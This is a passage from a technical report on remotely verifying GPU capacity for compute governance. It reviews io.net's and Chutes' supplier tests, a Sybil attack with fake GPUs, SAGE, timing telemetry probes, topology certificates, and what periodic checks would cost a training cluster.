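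Memory tests can also mislead when a chip compresses data on the way to and from memory, as does an Intel GPU described in *Stencil Computation at the Intersection of AI and HPC* (2026). In that study, a program limited by memory bandwidth ran 2.3 times as fast when its arrays started as zeros rather than random values. Fixed patterns like those in DCGM's simplest memory test would compress very well on such a chip and could make its memory seem much faster than it is.

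If the operator could choose the data, a chip running 13% slow could pass for a normal A100. That difference is too small to make an A100 look like an H100, but it is far larger than the 2.5% margin available when a verifier compares a chip with its own record. This is another reason to fill the matrices with random-looking data, and the verifier should set the time limit using data of the same kind.

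The data also have to stay random throughout the test. Suppose the verifier builds the chain from 16-bit floating-point matrices with 32,768 rows and columns and entries of typical size 1. Each product multiplies the typical size by √32,768, or about 181. After two products it is 32,768, and about one entry in twenty exceeds 65,504, the largest value the format can hold. By the third product, every entry is an invalid value, or NaN. In a talk on machine learning systems, He described someone whose training run sped up after the model filled with NaNs, because the transistors had so little switching to do. The same would happen in the chain's last seventeen products. Worse, the final answer would be the same for every nonce, so anyone could store it. The verifier can prevent this by scaling down each result. The exact-arithmetic version avoids the problem because taking remainders keeps the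 numbers spread over the same range.

### What the defences cost in repeatability

Defences against recognition and narrow tuning make the test less predictable for the operator, but most also make its results harder to compare.

A program tuned for one matrix size gains less if the verifier changes the size each time. But speed depends on the shape of the matrices as well as the amount of work. Multiplying a 1,024 × 16,384 matrix by a 16,384 × 4,096 one takes as many operations as multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Ma and colleagues timed both with the same 16-bit library, and the first took 0.57 milliseconds instead of 0.49, or 16% longer. A single time limit would have to allow for the slower shape, which leaves slack on the faster one. The verifier can avoid this by choosing from a few dozen shapes that it has already timed on each GPU model. Shuffling the order of a fixed set of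 tasks should affect the total time much less, because the total work stays the same.

**Secret variants.** Futuremark's altered shaders defeated the recognition with almost no drawback, because they changed the code but not the workload. The ATI card's score changed by less than 2%, and part of that change came from ATI's own special-casing. Changing the workload has more drawbacks. *The Alberta Workloads for the SPEC CPU2017 Benchmark Suite* added five inputs for SPEC's XML program and found that the program behaved very differently across them. Every such variant needs its own baseline, and the operator can study the variant after its first use. An operator accused of failing also can't check the result until the verifier publishes the variant.

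**Surprise timing** is the most useful defence if the verifier cares about what happens between tests. A chip that is missing half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being present for ten independent surprise tests, whereas its owner could easily bring it back for ten announced ones. But the chip will be hot and busy when a surprise test starts. The verifier must either accept more variable results or give the operator a few minutes to clear the node, which is also enough time to hide some kinds of misuse. European regulators faced a similar choice when they moved emissions tests onto the road. They first allowed new diesel models to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. In 2020 they reduced this to 1.5 times the limit, with the extra 50% meant to cover the measurement error of portable instruments.

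An operator can't treat a test differently if it can't distinguish the test from a customer's job. The language-model test with secret questions comes close to meeting this condition. However, ordinary software keeps getting faster, as the MLPerf results showed, so the verifier would have to update the time limit often. The disguise also works only if the operator accepts jobs from strangers. A company that trains its own models would notice an outsider's job immediately. The verifier could instead ask such a company to repeat a randomly chosen stretch of its own training run, but the company would then have chosen both the program and the data, and the verifier would need access to both to check the answer.

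## GPU marketplaces that already challenge their suppliers: io.net and Chutes

Some GPU marketplaces rent out hardware that belongs to strangers. A supplier connects a machine over the internet, states which GPUs it contains and earns payments, usually in a cryptocurrency, for making them available. A supplier who passes off a cheap card as an H100 gets paid for hardware they don't have, so the marketplace has to test machines it doesn't control. io.net and Chutes have both done this with heavy computing tasks, which is about as close as everyday practice comes to a performance challenge.

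### The fake GPUs of April 2024

In early 2024, io.net was preparing to reward its suppliers with a new digital token, and people connected fake machines to claim a larger share. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, wrote that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in a single spike, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. He called it a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. The methods included selling virtual GPUs and using leaked user IDs to make non-existent machines appear in io.net's public listing, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*.

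io.net said that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 when a security update coincided with a snapshot for its rewards programme. Shadid said that supply might stay low while partners rejoined, so some of the lost machines were probably genuine.

All these figures come from io.net, and outsiders doubted its counts. Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, pointed out that the numbers of available GPUs didn't seem to match. An io.net executive hinted that Shkreli had ulterior motives, but Protos notes that others also found the numbers hard to verify. io.net's own count fell from more than half a million nodes to 120,000 "verified" ones after it ran tests, and then to around 12,000 GPUs that it considered real, active and able to join a cluster.

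The figure of 120,000 is the most useful for judging tests, because io.net had already verified those machines when it found that people had gamed this number too. It kept only a tenth of them. The other 90% may include genuine GPUs that were offline or couldn't join a cluster, so 90% is not the tests' error rate. But the first round of tests clearly let many fakes through, even though the attackers wanted only a share of a token and had no government backing.

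### io.net's hourly check

Io.net now tests each device every hour with a puzzle of the kind used in cryptocurrency mining. The device has to try numbers until it finds one whose hash fits a given pattern, such as starting with a certain number of zeros. Io.net can check the answer by computing a single hash. Io.net also checks that the device has as much memory as it reports. It tells suppliers to keep the whole device free and to expect a load that normally lasts no more than 15 minutes per hour.

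A fresh puzzle each time prevents precomputation, and the check takes almost no resources from io.net. The puzzle is much weaker as a test of AI hardware. Common hash functions scramble data with additions, shifts and logical operations on whole numbers, so they don't use the tensor cores, which do most of the computation in AI training. The SXM version of the H100 has 8,448 units for 32-bit whole-number arithmetic. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has 8,192 and runs them at a clock speed about a quarter higher. Unless the puzzle also needs a lot of memory, the gaming card should solve it slightly faster than the H100, even though the H100 multiplies 16-bit matrices at least three times as fast. Io.net recognises part of this problem and says the memory check is there to stop devices with similar hash rates from misrepresenting their capacity.

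In 2024, io.net and FLock.io announced a plan to test nodes with AI training tasks instead of random puzzles, as Okwatch reports in *io.net Partners with FLock.io to Develop First Proof of AI*. The check described in io.net's documentation still uses the puzzle.

#### Failures on honest machines

The search also depends on luck, and io.net warns that a correctly configured device has a slight chance of running out of time. If a device needs an average time *T* to find a solution, the probability that it is still searching at time *t* is e^(−*t*/*T*). If the limit is five times the average for an honest device, that device fails 0.7% of its tests, or about one a week at 24 tests a day. A device half as fast fails 8%, or about 14 a week, so it takes many tests to distinguish the two easily. Asking for many easier solutions in each test would reduce the role of luck, because the total time for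 1,000 solutions varies by only about 3%. A chain of matrix products doesn't depend on luck, because it takes a fixed number of operations.

Many of the other causes of failure don't involve dishonesty. Io.net's support page *Windows* tells suppliers to use a particular driver version, undo any overclocking and close programs that use the GPU, including web browsers and chat apps. Io.net also says Windows machines with more than three GPUs are likely to fail. Its page *Why Is My Worker Failing vRAM Test?*, about a separate memory test, lists network settings among the causes, although a network fault isn't evidence of a problem with a card's memory.

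A supplier's answer can be missing because the verifier is down. Io.net's status log, *Previous incidents* (2024), records at least four outages of its proof-of-work service between late July and late September 2024. A verifier that counted every missing answer as a failure would have wrongly failed suppliers during these outages.

### Chutes' matrix test

Chutes runs customers' AI applications on GPUs that belong to anonymous suppliers, whom it pays through a blockchain network called Bittensor. Its GPU test, GraVal, uses matrix multiplication, so it is much closer to an AI workload than a hash puzzle is. Chutes describes the test as a series of consecutive multiplications. The supplier's machine returns slices along the diagonals of the matrices, which avoids sending the whole result, and Chutes also considers how long the work took. According to its guide for suppliers, the starting data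 depend on information about the device, and 95% of the GPU's memory must be available for the multiplications. The test runs when a supplier adds a server and each time an application starts on it.

A card sold as an 80-gigabyte H100 needs 76 gigabytes free, whereas DCGM's basic memory test uses 75% of whatever memory the card has. Chutes also wants each server to have at least as much ordinary memory as GPU memory, so a card with too little memory could store the excess data there. Chutes has to rely on the time limit to detect this, since the link to ordinary memory is far slower than HBM.

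#### What the slices prove

For a single multiplication, the slices don't prove that the full product was computed, although Chutes says they do. Each diagonal entry of a product depends on only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, so computing all *n* diagonal entries takes about 2*n*² operations, instead of about 2*n*³ for the full product. With *n* = 32,768, this is 32,768 times less work.

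Chaining the multiplications fixes most of this weakness. Each step needs the whole previous result, so only the last multiplication can be cut down to its diagonal. In a chain of twenty, that saves 5% of the work. But this assumes the slices cover the whole diagonal, or that the machine is told which parts to return only after it has finished. If it were told in advance to return only a few entries, it could limit most of its work to the corresponding rows. Chutes keeps the program closed-source, so outsiders can't easily check how it chooses the slices.

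The software that does the multiplications may be a bigger limitation. Chutes uses clBLAS, an open-source library that runs on both Nvidia and AMD cards. It works in 32- and 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and predates Nvidia's tensor cores. If GraVal relies on it for all its arithmetic, the test measures the GPU's general-purpose units, as DCGM's targeted stress test does. A gaming card such as the RTX 5090 could then finish faster than an H100, and Chutes would depend mainly on the memory check to tell them apart.

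#### The encryption key

GraVal also produces an encryption key from the GPU's identifier and a random challenge. Chutes encrypts the traffic to the application with this key, so a machine that can't do the computation can't read customers' requests or earn money by answering them. A verifier that only collected answers would have no equivalent way to enforce the result.

The link to a particular chip is weaker. Chutes says the key ties the encrypted channel to the verified hardware, but a GPU's identifier is a serial number that software can read, so it isn't secret. Anyone who knows the identifier and can do the computation could presumably derive the key, so Chutes would still need simultaneous challenges or a signature from the chip.

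### From matrix tests to signed attestation

Chutes also offers hardware-signed attestation. Its servers run applications inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Chutes checks a signed statement from the Intel processor and Nvidia's signed GPU report. According to Agar's *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, Chutes runs these checks when the server starts, when it joins the network and each time it receives an application. The server's disk stays encrypted until the server passes the checks.

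Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* (December 2025) presented GraVal and signed attestation as layers of the same defence. They complement each other because the signature identifies the GPU model, while GraVal's computation shows that somebody has the speed and memory to do the work. Chutes acknowledges that a flaw in a TEE might let an attacker extract keys, which would leave the computation as the only evidence.

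Chutes has since come to rely mainly on signatures. In June 2026, Agar's *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* announced that all Chutes applications had moved to TEEs and that the validator, the system that checks suppliers, no longer needed GPUs. The validator had presumably used them to repeat suppliers' multiplications. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) rejects that approach because results differ between GPUs. Chutes' package page still describes GraVal, so the test may survive in some form, but the change suggests that Chutes saw less reason to pay for matrix tests once it could get signed reports from Nvidia. Chutes also wanted to give customers privacy, which a performance test can't provide. Manifold Labs' *Intel Whitepaper* describes another network of untrusted suppliers that relies on signed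 attestation.

One drawback of the move is that the cheap older cards Chutes once encouraged suppliers to connect, such as the T4 and A10, can't produce Nvidia's confidential-computing reports. TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes' Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* says that some AI models had to be removed from the platform because they were incompatible with TEEs. Signatures also resolve only part of the original question. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that standard attestation doesn't establish who physically controls a machine.

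### Evidence that the tests work

Neither company appears to have published how often its test passes a fake GPU or fails a real one, and there seems to be no independent trial of either test. Chutes says that a slow GPU can't imitate a fast one, but this is a claim about GraVal, its own secret program. Agar calls open source "a practical prerequisite for any credible security claim". He is writing about the TEE software, which is public, but GraVal doesn't meet that standard. The TEE checks were not fully open to outsiders either in July 2026, when Agar (2026) wrote in *Last Week in Chutes* that Chutes was still building tools to let third parties calculate the expected measurements themselves.

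Independent reviewers can check a marketplace by renting its machines. Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried another marketplace for their review *GPU.net*. It advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers, but every SXM H100 and H200 gave a booking error. They eventually rented one PCIe H100 and a machine with two L40S cards, and one of the two machines had no GPU drivers. This kind of inspection is good at exposing inflated counts, but a few rentals can't establish an error rate.

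A customer could also test a rented GPU from the inside. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) times memory accesses to reveal how a chip is laid out. Nvidia's B200, for example, consists of two pieces of silicon, and crossing from one to the other adds 15.5 nanoseconds. A verifier can check the resulting certificate without a GPU. Because the method depends on a chip's structure, it might distinguish models with similar speeds, which a time limit can't do.

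*System Overview* describes what may be the best public precedent for the exact-arithmetic challenge, a smaller marketplace on Bittensor. Suppliers multiply matrices, commit to the result with a Merkle root and only then learn which parts they must reveal to the validator. The marketplace challenges only unrented machines to avoid interrupting customers, but a regulator would be at least as interested in the rented ones.

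### Dropping a supplier and accusing an operator

A marketplace can penalize a supplier without proving that it cheated. According to the *Overview* of its rewards, io.net repeats the puzzle before each hourly payout and can withhold rewards already earned. In July 2024, it stopped rewarding all AMD Threadripper processors after reports that people were using them to cheat, so honest owners lost their rewards too. Chutes immediately removes a supplier that fails an integrity check or doesn't respond. An honest supplier that is removed loses some income but can usually reconnect, and its customers move to another machine.

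A regulator can't ban a processor line because some of its owners cheat. An operator accused of diverting chips will contest the evidence, and a secret test would be hard to defend. Unlike io.net, a regulator will also mostly be checking real GPUs. Suppose a test catches 99% of fakes and wrongly fails 1% of honest machines. The table shows the probability that a machine is fake if it fails. The first row uses io.net's own figures, 12,000 real GPUs out of 600,000 connections. The second assumes one fake in 1,000.

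| Share of fakes before the test | After one failure | After two independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (io.net, April 2024) | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% (regulated fleet) | 9% | 91% |

Io.net could have dropped every machine that failed with almost no mistakes, but a regulator who did the same would be wrong ten times out of eleven. Retesting helps a great deal when failures are independent, such as those caused by bad luck with a hash puzzle. An outdated driver will cause the same failure again, so the regulator has to find out why a machine failed as well as retest it.

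This makes the false-alarm rate essential, and some research aimed at regulators does report one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current a GPU draws to detect training hidden among permitted work. The monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single alarm, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks.

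Marketplaces also have less reason than export-control regulators to care where a job runs. If a supplier secretly forwards a job to a genuine H100 in another country, the customer still gets an H100's work, and the marketplace may have little reason to object. For a regulator, that forwarding is the violation the test was meant to detect.

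## Tests built for untrusted GPUs: SAGE and timing telemetry

Academic researchers have worked on this problem longer than io.net and Chutes have, and they publish their designs, so outsiders can look for flaws. Their tests assume that someone may have tampered with the machine. The idea goes back to a 2003 test for ordinary processors.

### A test for genuine computers

Kennell and Jamieson's *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems* (2003) describes a hypothetical administrator whose file server should admit only trusted machines. A user borrows several hundred computers from a distant colleague and wants to connect them. The administrator can't inspect them all, so she needs a test that shows, over the network, that each machine is a real computer, not a simulation, and runs the operating system she expects.

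In the test, the machine adds up the contents of its operating system's memory in a pseudorandom order. As it goes, it mixes in details of the processor's internal state, such as how often an address was missing from a small table of recently used ones. A real processor produces these details as a by-product of its work, but a simulator has to calculate each one, which slows it down. The administrator's server sends the task as new program code each time and accepts only a correct sum that arrives before a deadline. The server gets the correct sum in advance, either from a slow simulation or from a trusted machine of the same model.

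Kennell and Jamieson tried this on a 133 MHz Pentium, which took 7.93 seconds. A general-purpose simulator on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 took 18.53 seconds, even though it skipped some of the hardware details. A simulator they wrote by hand for this one task took 10.72 seconds, and they made that the deadline. The deadline was therefore only 35% longer than the real Pentium's time, because the computer running the simulator had 18 times the clock speed. They acknowledged that faster computers and better simulators would gradually make older processors impossible to verify. Verifying GPUs raises the same problem with each new generation of gaming cards.

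A year later, Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004) attacked the design in *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*. They ran a slightly altered program on the genuine type of processor, and it produced the correct sum within the 35% margin. Kennell and Jamieson had worried mainly about someone imitating the hardware, but this attacker only had to imitate slightly different software. Shankar and colleagues had asked for the original program and not received it, so they attacked their own reconstruction. Kennell and Jamieson (2004) replied in *An analysis of proposed attacks against genuinity tests* that the attacks rested on misinterpretations of the published details.

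The attack does less damage to a performance challenge than to the original test, because the machine that passed did contain the right processor. A verifier measuring capacity doesn't mind which program finds the answer, as long as less capable hardware couldn't find it in time. The size of the margin still matters, because the operator can use any time between the honest answer and the deadline. Kennell and Jamieson's test also couldn't detect a second processor or a device attached to the memory connections.

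### SAGE

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2023) applied the idea to GPUs. It is for someone who wants to run a sensitive program on an A100 but doesn't trust the server's software. Its verifier runs on the same server in an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of the processor that the rest of the system can't read or change. A remote party first checks the enclave, which then checks the GPU.

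1. The enclave copies a program called the verification function into the GPU's memory. It sends a random challenge for each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors (the blocks of arithmetic units that make up the chip) and starts its clock.
2. Every thread on the GPU sets its starting values from the challenge and enters a loop. It reads one word of the verification function, from a location that depends on its checksum so far, and adds the word to the checksum. An attacker who has changed part of the function can't predict which read will hit the change, so they would have to intercept every read.
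3. Each read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles. Instead of waiting, the thread does shifts and additions that also alter the checksum. This leaves no idle time for an attacker to use.
4. The GPU adds up the checksums of all its threads and returns the total. The enclave accepts it if it matches the enclave's own calculation and arrived within the time limit.

The function also occupies all the registers, the chip's fastest storage. Each multiprocessor runs 2,048 threads with 32 registers each, which uses all 65,536. Any extra program would have to keep some of its values in shared memory, where access takes about 30 cycles instead of 4.

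Once the GPU passes, the checksum serves as a short-lived secret, because nobody else could have calculated it so quickly. The enclave and the GPU use it to agree on a lasting encryption key. The GPU needs random numbers for this and gets them from races between threads that write to the same memory. Tee and Happel's fingerprint also comes from a race between processing units, but they look for a pattern that repeats.

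#### Detecting one added instruction

Ivanov and colleagues measured four versions of the function. In the second, they added one instruction that does nothing, to represent the smallest possible tampering.

| Version | Share of peak speed | Running time | Time to check on an AMD server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0.494 s | 21.6 s |
| Basic plus one instruction | 98% | 0.498 s | 21.6 s |
| Self-modifying | 75% | 0.131 s | 10.0 s |
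| Self-modifying with an inner loop | 100% | 12.4 s | 497 s |

SAGE sets the time limit at the average running time plus 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.4964 seconds. With the extra instruction, even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds and exceeded the limit. SAGE estimates that an untampered GPU would exceed the limit about 0.5% of the time, in which case the enclave would repeat the test. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, about 500 would fail the first attempt and, if failures were independent, two or three would fail twice.

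The basic version has a known weakness, because an altered function could calculate its checksum from an untouched copy of the original. The self-modifying versions prevent this by rewriting one of their own instructions on every pass. But the A100 has no command to clear its store of recently used instructions, so the function has to be long enough to overflow it. In the third version, this leaves a quarter of the chip's capacity unused, which an attacker could exploit. The fourth version uses that capacity, but checking it takes more than eight minutes on the AMD server and 39 minutes on an Intel one. Ivanov and colleagues showed that they could detect a single instruction only for the version without this protection. They think Nvidia could solve the problem with a small hardware change.

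#### Whether SAGE could verify capacity

The gap between the time limit and the tampered run is 0.2 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel 20 kilometres through optical fibre and back. Ordinary variation in network delay would hide a gap that small, so the clock has to be inside the server. Ivanov and colleagues designed SAGE to avoid relying on secrets stored in hardware, which attackers might extract, but a remote party can trust the enclave only through Intel's hardware attestation, which relies on such secrets.

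SAGE also assumes that the verifier already knows the GPU's model, number of cores and clock speed, and that the attacker can change only software. The first version of the design, in *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), allowed for an attacker with physical access to everything except the inside of the GPU chip. Neither version suits an export-control verifier, who needs to find out whether the claimed GPU is present and so can't assume that it is.

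The function wouldn't provide much evidence of AI capacity either. It covers only half a megabyte of the GPU's 40 gigabytes of memory and does simple arithmetic that doesn't need the tensor cores. The AMD server takes 44 times as long to check the result as the GPU takes to compute it, whereas a matrix product is much faster to check than to compute. One server would need 25 days to check a single round for 100,000 GPUs, although it could do this in advance if the challenges stayed secret.

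Designers of such a test also can't easily know that nobody can write a faster program. Ivanov and colleagues arranged the machine instructions by hand, which made the function about 230% faster than a version from Nvidia's assembler. If they had relied on the assembler, an attacker with the same skills could have written the faster version and had plenty of time to spare.

In *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, Doku and Dinda (2025) call earlier software-only schemes "largely heuristic" because they set no proven lower limit on the work an attacker must do. Their own system evaluates a random polynomial over the contents of memory, a task with a proven minimum running time in a mathematical model of a computer. On a small ARM board, it checked 192 kilobytes in about 10 seconds and could detect a single malicious instruction. However, the verifier must physically possess the board, and nobody appears to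 have extended the proof to GPUs, which are much more complicated. A proven minimum for matrix chains would protect verifiers against future improvements on Strassen's algorithm.

### Four probes for a GPU in use

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) instead study whether a remote party that trusts neither the server nor the GPU can tell how heavily the GPU is being used. They give the GPU extra tasks, called probes, and look for delays. A GPU that is already running a large model should complete the probes more slowly.

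Three of the probes run continuously. In each round, the challenger sends fresh random values and times the answer. It subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay, averages the times over many rounds and compares the average with a limit. If the GPU is supposed to complete at least λ rounds per second, the limit is 1/λ seconds per round.

#### Hash puzzles and delay puzzles

The hash puzzle is the same kind of search as io.net's hourly check, but Monfared and colleagues use Argon2, a hash function designed to need a lot of memory, and give each thread one megabyte. The memory requirement makes the puzzle harder to solve efficiently on specialised mining chips. They solved 1,000 puzzles on a T4, a small data-centre GPU from 2018, and the times followed the exponential distribution expected from a search that depends on luck. Running TinyLlama, a language model that used about 2 gigabytes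 of memory, on the same GPU slowed the puzzles moderately, and running Qwen2.5-7B, which used about 9, slowed them more.

The second probe uses a verifiable delay function, a calculation that nobody can speed up by dividing it among processors, because each step needs the previous result. The GPU squares a very large number, takes the remainder after dividing by another number, and repeats this on the result for about a million steps. One such chain would leave most of the GPU idle, so Monfared and colleagues run 128 or 256 at once. The function also produces a short proof, so the challenger can check the result without repeating the calculation.

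On the T4, solving times varied much less for the delay puzzles than for the hash puzzles. The average time over *R* hash puzzles has a relative error of about 1/√*R*, so the challenger needs about 400 of them to measure the GPU's speed to within 5%. But the delay puzzles use the GPU's general-purpose units. As with io.net's puzzle, a good gaming card might solve either kind as fast as an H100.

#### GEMM puzzles

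The third probe uses the tensor cores to multiply pseudorandom 32,768 × 32,768 matrices in 16-bit arithmetic. This is the same matrix size used earlier to convert DCGM's stress test. On an H100, larger language models running alongside the probe caused longer delays because they competed for the same tensor cores.

In the puzzle designed by Monfared and colleagues, the GPU multiplies matrices until a result meets a target, so the time depends on luck, as it does in the hash puzzle. If each puzzle takes ten multiplications on average, at 0.12 seconds each, measuring the GPU's speed to within 5% would take 400 puzzles, or about eight minutes. The fixed chain of twenty products takes 2.3 seconds, which makes it clearly better for a capacity test.

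Five rounds of Freivalds' algorithm check the products, with at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing a wrong one. That might be enough for a probe that repeats all day, but a single test would need more rounds. A remote verifier would also have to avoid downloading the whole matrix, for example by sampling rows as in the exact-arithmetic challenge.

#### The memory-residency test

The fourth probe tests whether data are really in the GPU's own memory. The challenger first has the GPU store a large block of random data, 60 gigabytes in the H100 experiments. Later, at a random moment, it sends fresh nonces. The GPU must mix the nonces with the stored block in a series of Argon2 calculations and return a single hash. Each read depends on the result of the one before, so the GPU can't plan its reads ahead. If part of the block has moved to the server's ordinary memory, the GPU has to fetch it over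 the much slower PCIe link. The expected delay is

Δ*T* ≈ *S* / *B*,

where *S* is the amount of data to fetch and *B* is the speed of the link.

Monfared and colleagues took 550 measurements with the block either in the HBM or in the server's memory. The response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds, and the two cases were easy to tell apart. They remained distinguishable when the challenge came over a network. Running Qwen2.5-72B, a model too large for the H100, at the same time pushed part of the block out of the HBM and visibly delayed the answer.

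A gap of 350 milliseconds is more than a thousand times wider than SAGE's. Light in fibre could travel 35,000 kilometres and back in that time, so a verifier could run this test from anywhere in the world. For the same reason, a time limit set in the middle of the gap wouldn't reveal that a response came from a genuine H100 in another country.

The gap also depends on how much of the block is missing. If the gap shrinks in proportion, removing 6 of the 60 gigabytes would add only about 35 milliseconds, which delays on a busy network could hide. The gap would also be smaller on newer servers such as those with Nvidia's Grace Hopper design, where the link between the processor and the GPU is about seven times as fast as PCIe. That would reduce 350 milliseconds to about 50.

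The verifier would also probably have to send all 60 gigabytes of the block, because if it sent a short seed instead, the GPU could rebuild the data from it. Sending the block takes 48 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and 100,000 GPUs would need 6 petabytes in total. The language-model test in the MLPerf section avoids this by using a public model, which the operator can download once and copy to every GPU.

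#### Rounding as a sign of the GPU model

Monfared and colleagues propose to check a GPU's model using differences in rounding, which are a nuisance when a verifier compares digests from two GPUs. The GPU runs a fixed series of calculations with its data grouped in several ways. Nvidia's libraries choose different programs for each grouping, and the small rounding errors form a pattern that is the same for all GPUs of one model. The GPU hashes the pattern and uses the hash to scramble the 60-gigabyte block, so a different model should produce the wrong data.

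The pattern doesn't identify an individual chip. Monfared and colleagues accept that another GPU of the same model could answer in its place, and that the pattern is not a secure binding. The calculations are always the same and produce the same pattern, so an operator who had recorded it could replay it without the right GPU. A software update might also change the pattern on an honest operator's machine.

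### What the probes cost a working GPU

Monfared and colleagues ran each probe for ten minutes while language models ran on the same GPU. The three continuous probes noticeably increased power use, took up memory and reduced the models' tokens per second. The memory-residency test had almost no effect on power or speed. Its challenges came at random intervals of up to two minutes, so the GPU was free for other work most of the time.

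The memory test occupies memory the whole time. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, a 60-gigabyte block leaves 20 for everything else. That is enough to run a model with 7 billion parameters, which takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Training needs far more, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter for the model, its gradients and the optimiser state, before counting intermediate results. At that rate, 80 gigabytes can hold 5 billion parameters during training and 20 gigabytes can hold 1.25 billion, so a cluster would need four times as many GPUs to hold the same model.

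The permanent block therefore suits a chip whose owner has promised to leave it idle or to run only small models. Monfared and colleagues see the lost memory as a deterrent, since an owner who breaks the promise must either fail the test or run the large model slowly. For a chip with permission to train, the operator would have to save the job, clear the memory, load the block and restore the job afterwards. The test would then show that the memory exists, but not how the operator uses it between tests.

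A slow answer is also hard to interpret, because the GPU could be busy, overheating or a cheaper model. Monfared and colleagues compared busy GPUs with less busy ones, and near memory with distant memory, but did not test whether a cheaper GPU could pass as an H100. They set no formal time limits and report no false-positive or false-negative rates. They describe the probes as statistical indicators, not cryptographic proof that the work was done. The results are good evidence that the signals exist, but a regulator couldn't yet base an accusation on them.

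### Topology certificates

A topology certificate is meant to identify the chip that answers, not to measure how much work it can do. Alpay and Alpay's method, mentioned in the previous section, measures how long each multiprocessor takes to read from different parts of the memory. Only one multiprocessor reads at a time, so the others don't interfere. The resulting table of delays reflects the chip's physical layout. A short program summarizes the table and combines the summary with hashes of the code and settings to form the certificate.

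The layout differs clearly between generations:

| GPU | Multiprocessors | Layout found | Extra delay between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 80 | one memory area | none |
| H200 (2023) | 132 | two halves of 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 (2024) | 148 | two halves of 74 | 30 cycles |

A complete set of readings takes about 2.5 seconds. The readings probably wouldn't distinguish an H200 from an H100, but a bandwidth test can.

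The delays are also stable. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090 fully loaded for six hours, and the typical delay changed by only 0.09 cycles. They then compared it with an RTX PRO 6000. After they removed differences in overall speed, a simple classifier assigned all 358 multiprocessors to the right card. The test was easy because the cards are different models. They did not try to distinguish two cards of the same model, and rely on earlier research to show that this is possible.

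The certificate also includes a location check like the one IAPS describes. For the B200, network probes around the world placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents a relay, because a different chip elsewhere wouldn't have the same table of delays.

That argument works best for the situation they had in mind, where a customer rents a GPU and runs the measurement program on it. When a regulator checks an operator, the operator runs the program and could easily record a table that barely changes in six hours and send it again. The published certificate contains no nonce to prevent this. Tee and Happel's fingerprint has an advantage here because each seed produces a different response. Asking for fresh delays wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a fast device can always wait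 before it answers. A regulator could use the certificate to support a performance challenge, but not to replace one.

### What these designs add to diagnostics

The table compares the tests with DCGM on the requirements that DCGM fails.

| Test | Fresh input from the verifier | Who keeps the time | How the verifier checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGM | no | the tested server | reads the verdict |
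| SAGE | yes | an enclave in the server | repeats the calculation |
| GEMM puzzle | yes | the challenger | Freivalds' algorithm |
| Memory-residency test | yes | the challenger | repeats the hash with its own copy of the block |
| Topology certificate | no | the GPU's cycle counter | compares the layout with a known one |

The memory-residency test adds the most in practice because it requires the GPU to hold tens of gigabytes of data that it can't recompute, which the exact-arithmetic challenge doesn't require. A verifier could run the matrix chain and the memory test one after the other on the same drained node, with one nonce for both.

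Existing diagnostics could supply some of the code. DCGM measures the speed of the PCIe link, which determines the expected delay when data are outside the HBM. The verifier could adapt memtest to load the block and to check for faulty cells before blaming the operator. The GEMM puzzle could use DCGM's matrix sizes. SAGE could reuse very little, because its security depends on the exact order of its instructions.

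Burn-in could also provide one of the missing error rates. If a cloud company ran the probes on every new GPU, it would learn how often genuine GPUs fail them. If a probe passed 24,000 genuine GPUs, about as many as in SuperBench's first tests, without a false alarm, the company could be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was below about 0.0125%, or at most 12 or 13 false alarms in a round of 100,000. SuperBench's method for learning a pass threshold from a fleet could then set the time limit. Burn-in can't show how often a fake would pass, since everything it tests is genuine. To measure that, someone would have to run the same challenges on older accelerators and gaming cards, using the fastest programs skilled engineers can write for them.

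## What periodic checks would cost a training cluster

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 nodes provides 16.8 million GPU-hours a week. The simplest estimate of a check's overhead is the share of those hours it uses.

### Share of capacity

The table shows the cost of five schedules at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The 35-minute and 2.25-hour tests correspond to DCGM's two longest levels, and the last row corresponds to io.net's maximum hourly load.

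| Check of every GPU | Share of capacity | GPU-hours per week | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes, weekly | 0.35% | 58,000 | $160,000 |
| 35 minutes, daily | 2.4% | 408,000 | $1.1 million |
| 2.25 hours, weekly | 1.3% | 225,000 | $620,000 |
| 1 second, hourly | 0.03% | 4,700 | $13,000 |
| 15 minutes, hourly | 25% | 4.2 million | $11.5 million |

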